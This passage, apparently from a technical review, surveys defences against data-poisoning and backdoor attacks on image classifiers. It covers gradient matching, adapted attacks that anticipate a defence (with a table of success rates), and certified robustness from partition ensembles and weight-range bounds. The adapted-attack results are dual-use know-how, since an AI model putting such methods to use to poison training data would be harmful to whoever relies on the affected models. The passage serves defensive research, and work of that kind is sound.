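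This defence offers the clearest evidence that leaving poisons unfitted can stop an attack. Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of defended networks and found that the networks assigned poisons near the target to the target's class, contradicting the poisons' training labels. Their clearest example was an attack on a pretrained network, but they also saw poisons reclassified after gradient matching against a network trained from scratch. Sanyal and colleagues had also found that adversarially trained networks did not fit some random labels.

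Ordinary adversarial training also makes a network's output more stable around each training image, but in Liu and colleagues' comparison it reduced the success rate of gradient matching only from 75% to 60%. The difference is three attacks out of 20, which could be chance. If the attack needed small regions in image space, a larger drop might be expected. However, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so this training may have been too mild to remove such regions.

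### Attacks that anticipate the defence

An attacker who knows which defence the victim uses can take it into account when preparing the poisons. Borgnia and colleagues tested gradient matching with and without such adaptation:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Private training, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Private training, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
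| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Worst of several cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The last method covers part of each image in several different ways and trains on the version with the highest loss.

Testing a defence against an adapted attack helps to show whether it works by limiting each example's influence or by disrupting the attacker's preparations. The private training with more noise limited each example's influence equally in both tests, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time without adaptation and 40% with it. Much of the original protection must therefore have come from disrupting the attacker's preparations. Limiting each example's influence, or the general damage to training, seems to have had some effect too, because the adapted attack still succeeded much less often than the 90% it achieved without a defence.

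Other defences held up better against adapted attacks. Geiping and colleagues adapted their attacks wherever they could, but gradient matching still failed in all 20 trials against networks trained on simulated poisons. Adapting *Sleeper Agent* to *Friendly Noise* raised its success rate from 21.5% to about 31%, a difference within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues did not test an adapted attack on EPIC. They expect one would need poisons with similar gradients, which would take a lot of resources to prepare, but leave open whether a clever choice of images could produce such poisons.

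### The cost for rare images

The prediction about rare images has been tested less than the one about attack success. Most of these studies report only overall accuracy, which does not show which images a defence harms.

Feldman and Zhang's networks lost 2.54 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained without the influential memorised images, which gives a rough idea of how much these interventions should lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by similar amounts with *Friendly Noise* (2.0 points), training on simulated poisons (2.2) and the mild version of EPIC (2.4). Private training lowered accuracy by 10 to 22 points, far more than the loss of a few memorised images could explain. The comparison is loose, because CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100 and memorisation probably matters less there.

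The misclassified test images that Sanyal and colleagues matched to unfitted training images are more direct evidence.

EPIC did not lower accuracy when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network. Accuracy was 94.7% without EPIC and 94.8% with it, although EPIC still removed isolated examples. The earlier layers had already trained on CIFAR-10, so they could have learned from the rare images beforehand. This fits the idea that a network trained from scratch loses accuracy when rare images are removed, but a smaller training set could also explain the drop.

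### Ensembles that contain each poison

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence by Levine and Feizi, limits the influence of a poisoned image without changing how closely a network fits it. The defender divides the training data into N separate parts, trains one network on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Since each training image belongs to only one part, altering it can change at most one vote.

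This gives a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given size can change a prediction. If the leading label has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, then R altered images cannot change the result as long as

p₁ − p₂ > 2R/N.

If 70 of 100 networks vote "bird" and 20 vote "dog", the prediction is certified against any known or future attack that alters up to 24 images.

The guarantee from voting is weak for small datasets. Even a unanimous vote of 100 networks is safe against only 49 altered images, or about 0.1% of CIFAR-10. Certifying any prediction against 500 altered images, or 1%, would require more than 1,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 50 images. Those networks would be much less accurate.

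Backdoors need a stronger certificate, because the attacker also changes the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the ensemble with random noise on the test image. In its simplest form, the bound on how far the attacker can shift the probability of any label is

R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ,

where δ is the largest shift that a permitted change to the test image could cause on its own. With 10 altered images, 100 networks and δ = 0.2, the total is 0.28, so the leading label must be ahead by more than 0.56.

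The permitted changes to the test image are small. In one MNIST experiment the limit was a distance of 0.2, whereas a 3-by-3-pixel trigger can move an image by up to 3. The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they do not show how well the method works on networks trained from scratch.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify a single network in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. For each weight, their method keeps a range containing every value the attacker could cause. At each training step, it widens the ranges to allow for the worst possible poisons in the batch and the effects of earlier ones. After training, it checks whether any network within the ranges would make the error the attacker wants. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must clip the gradients, because a single unbounded gradient would make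 the ranges infinite.

The ranges can become very wide. Suppose each batch of 100 contains one poison, which can change its own gradient for a weight by up to 1 before the batch is averaged, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step can then widen the weight's range by 0.001 in either direction. This adds up to 1 after 1,000 steps, even before counting how earlier changes affect later gradients. The method also assumes the worst poisons for each weight separately, although there may be no single set that is worst for all of them. Failing to certify a network therefore does not mean that an attack exists.

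In a partition ensemble, each member can still interpolate its own part of the data and form regions of any shape around single points, but the vote keeps a few poisons from affecting the final prediction. The other defences change both how closely a network fits single points and how much those points affect its predictions. The vote also limits the influence of useful rare examples. If a test image depends on one similar training image, only one member will have seen that training image, and the others can outvote it.
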